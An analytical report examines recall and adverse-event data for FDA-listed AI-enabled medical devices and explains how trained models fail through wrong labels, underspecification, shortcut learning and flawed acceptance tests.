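A manufacturer could estimate these rates from its own records by dividing the faults it found before release by all the faults found so far. The estimate would be too high, especially for specification faults that appear only in rare conditions. In the original example, testing finds 50 of the 100 specification faults. If users have reported only ten of the other 50, the manufacturer will calculate a detection rate of 83% instead of the true 50%.

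## Recalls and injury reports for AI-enabled devices

AI-enabled devices fall under the same recall and reporting rules as other medical devices. They are the devices on the FDA's list of authorized products that use machine learning or other AI. The list held 1,247 devices in August 2025, according to Healthcare Brew (2025). Manufacturers have recalled about one in twenty of the AI-enabled devices that researchers have studied, and software is the most common recorded cause. But most of the available recall texts describe ordinary faults in software, hardware or chemicals, and few point to the learned component, which is the part whose behavior comes from training on data instead of hand-written rules.

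### Four counts of recalls

Four studies have linked the FDA's list to recall records. Chen and colleagues analyzed cause codes for AI-enabled devices as a separate group. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined which kinds of devices and companies had recalls. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) mainly examined the evidence in the FDA's public summaries but also counted recalls and injury reports. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) modeled the time from authorization to recall.

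| Study | AI-enabled devices | Latest authorization | Devices recalled | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | March 2024 | Not stated | 162 |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 2024 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | July 2023 | 40 (5.8%) | 113 |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | August 2024 | 43 (4.8%) | Not counted |

The recall totals differ partly because the studies counted different things. Chen and colleagues counted database records for devices with 510(k) clearance. Lee and colleagues counted every pairing of a recall number with a device, so one recall number covering three listed scanners adds three to their total. Lin and colleagues searched by clearance or approval number and included the few devices that reached the market by other routes. They report 111 recalls of 39 devices, although the rows of their table add up to 112. Ren and colleagues recorded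 only whether and when each device had a recall.

The number of recalled devices also varies between studies by more than the differences in their device lists can explain. Lee and colleagues studied 47 more devices than Ren and colleagues and found 17 more with recalls. Lee and colleagues' search ended about three months later, which might account for a few of the 17. Most of the gap probably comes from how the researchers matched recalls to devices. A manufacturer may hold several clearances for successive versions of one product, and it is not always clear which one a recall concerns.

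In Lin and colleagues' table, one device had 27 recalls, and the five devices with the most recalls account for more than half of the total. Any percentage of recalls therefore mostly describes a handful of products, and a study that missed one of them could get quite a different result.

The percentages of recalled devices also understate the lifetime risk of recall, because many devices on the list are new. Lee and colleagues allowed for this by estimating how long devices go without a recall. They estimate that manufacturers recall 3.4% of AI-enabled devices within one year of authorization, 6.5% within three years and 8.2% within five.

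### Recorded causes

"Software design" was the cause code for 68 of the 162 recalls that Chen and colleagues studied, or 42%. Two codes for software changes covered seven more, for a software total of 75, or 46%. Manufacturers were still investigating another 37 recalls (23%). Excluding those, software accounted for 75 of 125 recalls, or 60%. The share for all 162 will also be about 60% if the open cases turn out like the closed ones, but it could range from 46%, if none of them involves software, to 69%, if all of them do.

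Software's 9% share of recalls of other 510(k) devices is a poor comparison because many of those devices contain no software. Among records that mention "software", the share is 39%, or 41% excluding open cases. The share for AI-enabled devices is higher still, but there are so few recalls that one company's troublesome product could account for the difference.

Lin and colleagues attributed 85 of 113 recalls (75%) to software. They classified recalls by their stated reasons rather than the FDA's codes, so they could recognize software problems filed under "device design" or still under investigation. If every recall with either label in Chen and colleagues' data involved software, the share there would be 77%, but it is unlikely that all of them did. The different mix of devices probably explains some of the gap between the two studies.

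Lee and colleagues grouped recalls by what went wrong for the user or patient. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common, accounting for 109 of the 182 recalls (60%) and about 935,000 units. Delayed or lost functions accounted for 44 recalls, physical hazards for 14 and biochemical hazards for 13. A diagnostic error can begin with a coding mistake, a missing requirement, unsuitable training data or a bad batch of chemicals, so the 60% is not the share of recalls involving an algorithm error.

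None of these schemes separates specification faults from implementation faults. Chen and colleagues write that many recalls of AI-enabled devices result from implicit assumptions in algorithm design, for example about dose calculations or diagnostic thresholds. Such an assumption would often be a specification fault. However, they support the claim with a 2017 paper on software recalls in general. Their own data contain only the cause codes, and they leave a closer reading of each recall to future work.

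### Clinical validation as indirect evidence

Since the causes don't reveal where faults began, another approach is to look at how manufacturers tested the devices. A study with real patients or their data may expose wrong or missing requirements that verification doesn't catch. If devices without such studies have more recalls, specification faults could be one reason. The inference is indirect, since a clinical study can also expose coding errors.

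Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for devices with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The odds are the number of recalled devices divided by the number without a recall. Recalled devices with no reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those tested on existing data and 2.0 for those tested in a prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time.

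Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) began within a year of clearance, about twice the rate in an earlier study of all 510(k) devices. Lee and colleagues suggest that the 510(k) process may overlook early failures of AI. But the pattern could also arise because the devices were new. The study ended in November 2024, so any recall it included of a device cleared that year was necessarily early. A device recalled several times in its first year is also counted several times. The timing of a recall doesn't show which kind of fault caused it, because a new product can contain coding errors as well as untested requirements.

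Ren and colleagues' raw figures are consistent with the idea that clinical studies matter. Manufacturers recalled 2.6% of the 505 devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% of the 218 without one, and 7.2% of the 180 for which this information was missing. Most of this difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. After adjustment, a device with missing information was 39% more likely to be recalled at any given time than one with a study (hazard ratio 1.39, 95% credible interval 0.84 to 3.52). That interval is compatible with no effect, a slightly protective one or a large increase in risk. Ren and colleagues still describe the risk as higher because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1.

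The model also predicts the chance of a recall within a year for a typical radiology device that combines software and hardware and has no reported safety problems. The chance is 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. This is a difference of about a third, compared with a threefold difference in the raw data, and the intervals around the two predictions overlap almost completely.

Hardware is probably one reason for the change. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of the 239 devices with both software and hardware, but only 2.1% of the 664 software-only devices. The adjusted hazard ratio for devices with both was 4.45 (interval 1.92 to 10.66), which is much stronger evidence than the result for clinical studies. A scanner has motors, detectors and a patient table that can fail. A new model may also reach the market on technical tests alone because it resembles an older one.

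Differences in hardware could explain the whole gap in recall rates between devices with and without a clinical study. Suppose studies make no difference, and the recall rate is 12.1% for devices with hardware and 2.1% for those without. If 57% of devices without a study included hardware but only 5% of those with one did, their recall rates would be 7.8% and 2.6%, as in the raw data. The real difference in hardware is probably smaller, in which case it explains only part of the gap. Lee and colleagues adjusted for medical specialty, company type and year of clearance but not for hardware, so their odds ratio of 2.8 may be too high.

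Ren and colleagues may instead underestimate the influence of clinical studies. Their statistical method pulls weak effects toward zero to avoid false findings when a model has over 30 variables and only 43 recalls. They also adjusted for whether anyone had reported problems with the device. If a poorly tested device misreads scans, users may complain before the manufacturer recalls it. Those complaints are part of how poor testing leads to a recall, so adjusting for them hides some of the effect. The true influence could lie between the two estimates.

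Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls and 99% of the recalled units. The adjusted odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for their devices (confidence interval 2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too quickly. The difference could also arise because large public companies make more of the complex machines, sell them to more hospitals and have bigger departments for finding and reporting faults. Among recalled devices, 40% of those from private companies lacked validation, compared with 78% for established public companies and 97% for smaller public ones, so the effects of company type and testing are hard to separate.

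Some devices with no reported validation may still have been validated. Lee and colleagues relied on the FDA's public summaries, which may leave out studies that manufacturers did. The two studies give some reason to think that clinical testing prevents recalls, but they can't show how many of those recalls would have involved wrong requirements.

### Faults outside the learned component

Given the strong effect of hardware, many recalls of AI-enabled devices may have nothing to do with AI. The FDA lists whole products, so if a scanner uses a trained model to sharpen its images, a recall for a jammed patient table counts as a recall of an AI-enabled device.

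Lin and colleagues give examples of the recall reasons for each of their 40 devices. Two had lubricating grease that caused marks on images of the head, two had a faulty locking mechanism that prevented scanning, and one had a probe handle that could crack. The software problems include lost data, images assigned to the wrong patient and scanners that failed to start promptly. Devices without a learned component can also fail in all of these ways.

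*Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) describes six Class II recalls in more detail. The last column of the table is an interpretation of the paper's summaries.

| Device | Reason for recall | Units | Apparent location of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario blood glucose system | The Android app could log one reading twice | 126,271 | Ordinary app software |
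| BodyGuardian heart monitor | An unvalidated link between phone software and monitors could make data inaccurate | 8 | Connection between components |
| Incisive CT scanner | Image artifacts or wrong orientation labels could lead to misdiagnosis | 828 | Scanner software |
| UniCel DxH 600 blood analyzer | After a disruption in data acquisition, the system could wrongly exclude some data | 1,408 | Data acquisition or processing |
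| BioPlex 2200 antibody test | Reagent packs with a weak signal gave false negatives | 8,804 | Chemicals |
| Sight OLO blood test kit | Bacterial contamination could raise platelet counts | 7,450 | Test kit |

Mitra and colleagues present all six as software recalls that could lead to a wrong diagnosis or treatment, although the last two concern chemicals and contamination. None clearly involves a learned component. The CT scanner is the least certain case because a trained image-reconstruction model could also produce artifacts, but a wrong orientation label looks like an ordinary programming or configuration error.

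The Dario app saved a reading twice, a fault that resembles the duplicate documents in Garousi's study of a business software company. The cause could be a coding error, or the specification may never have covered the situation that led to the duplicate. The BodyGuardian text suggests a gap in validation, because the manufacturer had not validated the combination of phone software and monitor.

About three of the 40 devices in Lin and colleagues' table have a stated problem that could easily be a failure of the learned component. One had low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis, another gave incorrect measurements, and the third produced incorrect estimates because it included unintended video frames. Even the third case is ambiguous, because a trained model may have selected the wrong frames, or ordinary code may have passed extra frames to a model that then worked as trained.

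The figure of three in 40 suggests that learned components cause a minority of recalls, but it is not a reliable estimate, since the table gives only a few examples even for the device with 27 recalls. Learned components could still make mistakes often. Suppose the FDA clears a detection program that finds 90% of tumors. Each tumor it misses is consistent with the performance that the manufacturer promised, so a single miss is no reason for a recall. But a coding error that swaps two patients' images plainly violates the specification. Recalls may therefore overrepresent faults in ordinary software, where one example is enough to show that something is wrong.

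Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* shows that AI devices with similar numbers of adverse event reports can have very different numbers of recalls. Radiation treatment planning software had 136 reports and 45 recalls. HeartFlow's software, which simulates blood flow in the heart's arteries, had 137 reports and no recalls.

### Reports of malfunctions and injuries

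Adverse event reports can describe a single wrong result, so they might reveal failures of learned components that never lead to a recall. Researchers had studied similar reports for health software before AI-enabled devices became common. In *Using FDA reports to inform a classification for health information technology safety*, Magrabi, Ong and colleagues (2012) searched nearly 900,000 MAUDE reports from January 2008 to July 2010 and found 436 separate events that involved health information technology. Two people classified each of the 712 problems in these events and attributed 96% to the machine and 4% to the interaction between people and computers. Patients were harmed in 46 events (11%), and the researchers linked four deaths to the technology.

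For AI-enabled devices, the number of reports again depends on the search. Lin and colleagues found 489 reports for 36 devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports to AI-enabled devices with 510(k) clearance. Mitra and colleagues found more than 1,460. An earlier analysis examined 266 reports more closely, after its researchers confirmed that all 25 devices involved used machine learning.

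| Reports | Period | Number | Share with injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health information technology (Magrabi and colleagues) | 2008–2010 | 436 events | 11% |
| 25 confirmed machine-learning devices | 2015–2021 | 266 | 16% |
| AI-enabled devices (Babic and colleagues) | 2010–2023 | 943 | 9% |
| AI-enabled devices (Lin and colleagues) | Up to November 2024 | 489 | 6% |
| AI-enabled devices (Mitra and colleagues) | 2015–2024 | Over 1,460 | About 8%, injuries only |

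The share of reports that involve harm is broadly similar for AI-enabled devices and earlier health software. These percentages aren't rates of harm per use, so they can't show which technology is safer. The 16% figure is the highest partly because the researchers read the narratives and counted extra exposure to X-rays as harm. Extra exposure accounted for 23 of their 43 harmful events, often because a scan stopped partway and staff had to repeat it.

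Even the few reported deaths are poor evidence against a device. Both deaths in Babic and colleagues' data involved users of the Dario glucose meter, and nothing in either report suggests that the meter contributed. In one report, the user's husband mentioned many other health problems.

A few products dominate these reports too. A bioMérieux system that identifies microbes accounted for 319 of Babic and colleagues' 943 reports and the Dario meter for 275, together 63% of the total. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that the two products are unusually bad, since their manufacturers may report more diligently.

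Most reports on the bioMérieux system concerned misidentified microbes. The system compares a sample's test results with a library of known profiles, and many errors seem to have come from limits in that library. In such cases, the code may compare the profiles correctly while the device still gives the wrong answer. The Dario reports mostly involved wrong glucose readings, and the company attributed many of them to users, including one who used expired test strips.

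### How often the algorithm was involved

In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley and three co-authors reviewed 429 reports on AI-enabled devices and judged that 108 (25%) were potentially related to AI. Another 148 (34%) contained too little information to decide. If AI played a part in all of those as well, the total would be 60%. The true share could also be below 25%, because AI may have had no part in some of the 108 reports judged potentially related.

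The analysis of 266 reports attributed a smaller share of events, 25 (9%), mainly to an algorithm that had processed its data wrongly. Most events, 218 (82%), involved the data going into the device. In 203 of these, the device captured no data, for example because a part broke or a scan stopped midway. In the other 15, the data contained errors, such as an image with part of the body cut off.

But one model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports. If all 184 concerned input, only 34 of the other 82 (41%) did, while up to 25 (30%) concerned algorithm errors. The finding that input causes most problems therefore depends heavily on one model's mechanical problems. Mitra and colleagues' larger collection gives the finding some support, since its most common problem was poor image quality, with 421 reports, compared with 103 for false negatives.

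Two of Mitra and colleagues' examples show that a patient's experience of a device failure does not reveal its cause. In 2019, the Zio AT heart monitor missed an irregular rhythm because of a Bluetooth connection problem. In 2024, an AI algorithm used with another monitor, the LINQ II, classified an episode of atrial fibrillation as false. In both cases the system failed to report an abnormal rhythm, but only the second failure came from the learned component.

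Manufacturers and users may also disagree about the cause. Patsnap summarizes a Reuters investigation into reports that Medtronic's LINQ II heart monitor had missed abnormal rhythms. Medtronic reviewed the reports and concluded that the device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to how the data was displayed and to user confusion. Medtronic has the best access to the recordings, but it also has an interest in finding that its device worked.

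The HeartFlow software shows how hard it can be to assign blame for an error, even with full access. It uses a trained model to extract the shape of the heart's arteries from a CT scan and a separate physics-based model to calculate the blood flow, and a human analyst is also involved. Babic and colleagues describe a case from January 2019 in which the result was negative, but the patient later had serious chest pain and a further scan revealed the error. HeartFlow's investigation blamed the analyst. A doctor could not have told from the wrong result alone whether the scan, the trained model, the physics-based model or the analyst was at fault.

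Comparing reports from before and after a manufacturer adds AI to a product does not prove that the AI caused any change. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a Reuters special report, describes TruDi, a system that guides surgeons during sinus operations. Its manufacturer announced the addition of machine learning in 2021. In roughly the three years before that, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Even a sharp rise afterward could have other causes. Surgeons may have used the system more often, the manufacturer may have changed other parts at the same time, and publicity about AI may have encouraged people to report.

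### Correct results and harmful use

In the analysis of 266 reports, 18 events (7%) involved mistakes in how people used a device, and ten of these (56%) harmed a patient. The other 248 events were problems with the device itself, and 33 of them (13%) caused harm. Reported use problems were therefore about four times as likely to involve harm as reported device problems.

Reporting rules may account for some of this difference. A manufacturer must report a malfunction that could cause serious harm if it happened again, even if nobody was hurt the first time. If someone misuses a working device and no harm results, there may be nothing to report. Harmless use problems would then be missing from the data, which would make use problems look more dangerous overall than they are.

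Five people used a consumer heart monitor during a heart attack and received the result "normal sinus rhythm". The monitor detects certain irregular rhythms, not heart attacks, and a person having a heart attack can have a normal rhythm. One user delayed seeking help because of the result and believed the delay had probably caused more damage. The manufacturer called the events use errors and cited the device's labeling.

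In those cases the learned component may have worked correctly. Better code or a more accurate model for detecting irregular rhythms would not have helped. People with chest pain were likely to consult a heart monitor, and the specification could have required a clear warning beside every normal result. By the test applied earlier to investigated accidents, this is a specification fault if the manufacturer could have foreseen the misunderstanding. The case resembles that of the implanted drug pump with ambiguous time labels.

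Clinicians make similar mistakes. One person planning a radiation treatment at home, on a laptop with a small screen, apparently moved the target area by clicking the wrong function. Nobody caught the change in the later review, and the patient received radiation in the wrong place. In two reports about radiation planning software, the manufacturer said the device had worked as designed but that the company would consider making it easier to use. A count of malfunctions would leave out such cases, even though a change to the requirements might prevent similar errors.

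### Errors that no single report can show

Missing information limits all of these studies. In Babic and colleagues' data, 73% of reports on AI-enabled devices omit whether a health professional filed them, compared with 43% for devices in general. The event date is missing from 32%, and the location from all of them. Location especially matters for a learned component because a model may perform well at the hospitals that supplied its training data and poorly elsewhere.

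Complete forms would still miss some failures. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device has not necessarily malfunctioned, since an 80% estimate allows for this. But if the device gives the same estimate to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, the estimates are clearly wrong, because about 80 should have it. No patient or doctor could discover this from a single result. Unless someone compares the estimates with the outcomes for the whole group, nobody has a malfunction to report, and the manufacturer has no reason to begin a recall.

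## What can be wrong in the specification of a trained model

A device can give systematically wrong estimates even when its code has no errors, because its developers may have trained the model on unsuitable data or toward the wrong target. In hand-written software, an investigator can look for this kind of mistake in the requirements document, but much of a trained model's specification lies in choices about data and scoring that developers may never have written down as requirements.

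### The parts of the specification

Developers train a model on a set of examples, each with an input *x*, such as an X-ray, and a label *y*, which is the answer the model should give. They also choose a loss function *L*, a formula for how bad each wrong answer is. The training program then adjusts the model *f* to make the average value of *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) small. The patient's health enters this calculation only through the examples and their labels.

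Developers usually finish by testing the model on a random sample of the data that they held back from training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes passing this test as a kind of contract about the model's average performance on future data of the same kind. The contract doesn't cover performance on other kinds of data or for any particular group of patients.

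| Part | What developers decide | How it can be wrong although the code is right |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Who will use the output, and for which decisions | People consult a heart rhythm monitor during a heart attack |
| Label | What the model predicts | The cost of care stands in for the need for care |
| Training population | Whose data the model learns from | The images come from only a few types of camera |
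| Loss function | How much each kind of error counts | A missed cancer counts no more than a false alarm |
| Decision threshold | The score at which the device acts | The device stays silent about patients who need treatment |
| Acceptance test | Which results are good enough for release | The test images contain the same misleading clues as the training images |

A loss function can be wrong in how it weights different errors. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have cancer. A model that calls everyone healthy makes 10 errors, while a model that finds nine of the cancers but raises 50 false alarms makes 51. If all errors count equally, the first model scores better, even though it finds no cancers. If a missed cancer counts as much as 100 false alarms, the first model has a total loss of 1,000 and the second has 150. The threshold involves a similar trade-off, because lowering it catches more cancers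 but causes more false alarms.

### A model that predicted cost instead of need

The best-documented case of a wrong label comes from care management, not from a device recall. American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose which patients with complex needs get extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that one such algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were.

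The researchers had unusual access to the algorithm's inputs and risk scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital, and to the patients' later health and costs. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

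The algorithm predicted cost well. Among patients in the top 5% of predicted risk, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile of predicted risk, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to barriers such as poverty, discrimination and distrust of the health system. An algorithm that predicted cost accurately therefore had to underestimate how sick Black patients were.

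To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models in the same way on different labels and compared the patients each model ranked at or above the 97th percentile.

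| Label | Black share of selected patients | Selected patients' share of all costs | Selected patients' share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share, although the training method stayed the same. The first model would still have done better on an acceptance test based on total cost. The gain is smaller than in the simulation partly because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, while a real model has to predict them.

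Doctors' review corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, close to the 18.3% expected if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients across the country. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The manufacturer and the researchers planned to include an improved version in a later release, but the paper predates any such release.

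Since then, the case has become a standard example of label bias. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* asks developers whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* makes the stronger claim that the algorithm would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the findings come from one algorithm at one academic center. The manufacturer's national data resolve the concern about relying on a single center, but not the concern about relying on a single algorithm. Other algorithms may well have the same problem, since an actuarial society's review of the ten most widely used ones also judged their accuracy by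 cost.

The wrong label is a specification fault because developers built the algorithm with cost as its target, and a test based on cost repeats the mistake. The label could count as a design fault if the specification is taken to be the algorithm's stated goal, to find patients with complex health needs, which was sound.

### Equal scores, different behavior

Even with the right label, a training process may produce any of many models that score about equally well on data held back from training. D'Amour and colleagues call such a process underspecified. The models may behave differently on other data, and a developer who looks only at the score cannot tell them apart.

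The researchers tested this by training the same model repeatedly and changing only the random seed, which sets the arbitrary numbers that training starts from. Across 50 copies of a general image classifier, accuracy on the standard test of ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The seed therefore affected accuracy much more on the pixelated photographs, which the standard test left out.

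D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in medical models. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' accuracy varied more on the new camera than on the standard test (p = 0.007). A similar experiment with a skin condition model gave weaker evidence. The copies seemed to differ more than chance would explain on one of the four skin types (p = 0.03), but four independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low about 11% of the time by chance.

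A third experiment tested a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records. The researchers trained 15 versions, with five seeds for each of three network structures. On the standard test, the versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. These details partly reflect hospital routine, since doctors order extra tests for patients who worry them. On the altered records, the versions did worse and their scores varied more. For two versions that differed only in their seed, the decisions that changed were mostly about different patients or different moments.

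Kidney function varies during the day, so there may be a medical reason for a model to use the time of day. But a version trained without the time scored just as well on the standard test. The developers could therefore have required the model to ignore the time without losing measured accuracy.

Underspecification therefore resembles a missing requirement. A manufacturer could require a model to stay accurate with every camera that clinics use, and reject any trained model that fails. The requirement has to apply to each trained model, because a test result for one doesn't carry over to the next. Recompiling unchanged code normally gives a program that behaves as before, but retraining a model with unchanged code and data may give one that behaves differently, even if it passes the same acceptance test.

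### Shortcuts in medical images

A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a clue that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper clinical connection to it. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer model that relied strongly on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The marks helped predict the labels of the training images, but they would be missing if the device examined a lesion before a doctor did.

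A model can also use the hospital where an image was taken as a shortcut. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* describes models trained on chest X-rays from two hospital systems with very different rates of pneumonia. The study measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A model trained on images from both systems reached 0.931 on a combined test, but only 0.805 and 0.733 on the two systems separately. A rule that used only each system's pneumonia rate reached 0.861 on the combined test.

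A hypothetical example shows how that is possible. Suppose one hospital has 300 pneumonia cases among 1,000 X-rays and another has 10 among 1,000. Ranking every X-ray from the first hospital above every X-ray from the second gives an AUC of about 0.78 without using any information from the lungs in the images.

Testing a model at another hospital does not always reveal a shortcut. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found that models for detecting COVID-19 relied on features other than the disease and failed at new hospitals. The paper also warns that success on outside data does not prove that a model relies on medically relevant signs. If the new hospital's images contain the same misleading clue, the model will still score well.

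The problem persists in newer models. Pathology foundation models are general-purpose models of tissue images that developers adapt to particular diagnoses. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) examined 20 of them. A simple classifier could identify the hospital an image came from with 91% to 100% accuracy, using each model's internal representation of the image.

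A model can encode the hospital without relying on it, so the researchers also measured whether hospital or tissue type had more influence on the model's representation of each image. They calculated a score, (*h* − *t*) / (*h* + *t*), where *t* is the image's average distance in that representation to the five nearest images of the same tissue type from other hospitals, and *h* is its average distance to the five nearest images of the other tissue type from the same hospital. A negative score means that the image is closer to the same-hospital images than to the same-tissue images. On the main test set, between 9% and 99% of images scored zero or below, depending on the model. When the researchers deliberately linked hospital and diagnosis in the training data for a further classifier, the models with lower typical scores lost more accuracy.

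An earlier study, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), provides more direct evidence that shortcuts cause wrong diagnoses. It traced errors in classifying cancer types to images of other cancer types from the same hospital. Corrections help only partly. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), an analysis of 20 models found that accuracy still dropped between hospitals after both the stain colors and the models' representations were adjusted.

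### Faulty acceptance tests

Acceptance tests can miss shortcuts that a model learned in training. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that test sets often contain the same misleading correlations as the training data, so a model that relies on them still scores well.

In tests of models that answer questions about medical images, the wording of a question can also give away the answer. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models from 2025 the questions from six widely used tests without the images. The models kept 70% to 80% of their original accuracy on average, and the medical tests were among the easiest to answer without images. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray test. It outscored every leading model and the radiologists on new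 questions from that test.

The 70% to 80% figure exaggerates the problem somewhat because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 60% on four-option questions with images and 45% without them. It has kept 75% of its accuracy. But random guessing would score 25%, so the model has kept only 20 of the 35 points it scored above chance, or 57%. Some of the remaining accuracy may also be legitimate, since a doctor can infer a lot from a patient's age and symptoms.

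Tests also differ in how much they depend on images. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on one set of questions when the researchers removed the images, while scores on another set stayed relatively stable. *MedQA-MM* (2026) recommends testing models with the text alone and with the answer options alone, to find clues that reveal the answer without the image. A manufacturer that skips these checks could approve a model that makes little use of the image, even if the test software works correctly.

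### A sound objective and the wrong rule

A model trained to detect pneumonia can instead learn to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from, if hospital and pneumonia are correlated in the training data. This can happen even when every X-ray is labeled correctly and the loss function is sensible. The developers specified the right task and the code contains no mistake, but the device fails at a new hospital.

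AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, distinguish this from a misspecified objective. When the objective is misspecified, as in the cost algorithm, the label or the loss function rewards the wrong behavior, so a better-trained model can make matters worse. In goal misgeneralization, the objective is right for every training example, but the system learns a different goal that happens to match it during training. The term usually describes systems that act to achieve something, which a pneumonia classifier does not do, but the classifier's failure arises in the same way.

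The case is hard to classify as either a specification fault or an implementation fault. An analyst could call it an implementation fault, since the finished model doesn't do what a sound specification calls for, but no programmer wrote the faulty rule and no reviewer could find it by reading the code. It could also be a specification fault, since nobody required the model to work when hospital and disease are no longer correlated. That classification is reasonable if the manufacturer could have foreseen the need for such a requirement. Differences between hospitals have been foreseeable since at least 2020, when DeGrave and colleagues published their results. But no manufacturer can list every clue a model might use, so some cases will fit neither category and deserve a separate one.

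To tell the possibilities apart, a recall investigator would need the training data, the label definitions, the model and the test records, as well as the cases that went wrong.

| Question about the failed cases | Misspecified label | Wrong rule learned | Coding error in the shipped device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the label, as defined, describe what matters for the patient? | No | Yes | Yes |
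| Does the model's output match that label? | Usually | No | No |
| Does the shipped device give the same outputs as the tested model for the same inputs? | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Does the output change when only a suspected clue changes? | Not necessarily | Yes | Not necessarily |

The last question requires an experiment. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends altering the suspected clue while preserving the clinical content, because finding hospital information inside a model doesn't prove that the model relies on it. For example, an investigator could change the stain colors in a tissue image and see whether the diagnosis changes. Retraining the model with several random seeds would also help. If every copy fails in the same way, the training data probably favor the shortcut, but if only some fail, the data didn't determine whether a model would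 learn it.

Investigators can use these checks only to test clues they already suspect, and Grisi and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure cannot identify a misleading factor that nobody has specified. A coding error in the training program, such as one that attaches labels to the wrong patients, could also look like a wrongly learned rule until somebody repeats the training from the original records. The FDA's public recall records contain none of the material needed to run these checks or repeat the training.

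### When AI writes the device software

AI systems now also write code for ordinary device software, which affects its mix of faults. If they remove a larger proportion of coding faults than of specification faults, the specification share of the remaining faults will rise. In the earlier invented example, testing left 50 specification faults and 20 coding faults, so the specification share was 71%. If AI halves the number of coding faults before testing and nothing else changes, 10 coding faults remain and the share rises to 83%. But if testing also misses 10% of coding faults instead of 5%, 20 remain and the share stays at 71%.

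*ReqEvolve* (Fahim and Ferrari, 2026) provides some evidence on where AI-written code goes wrong. The system it describes fills in details missing from a user's request, turns the result into testable criteria, and then writes tests and code. Using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the system made four attempts at each of 72 requests for new functions in 18 small Python projects. It succeeded in 257 of the 288 attempts (89%).

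The 31 failures seem at first to contradict the expectation that, with AI, mainly specification faults will remain. In 20 of them, the model wrote wrong code from correct inputs. Five came from selecting the wrong project files or missing necessary ones, and in six the AI judge had wrongly rejected working code. Fourteen failures involved code that ignored the project's existing components or functions that the system had written earlier. Fahim and Ferrari conclude that the model had more trouble completing the code and fitting it into existing software than knowing what to build.

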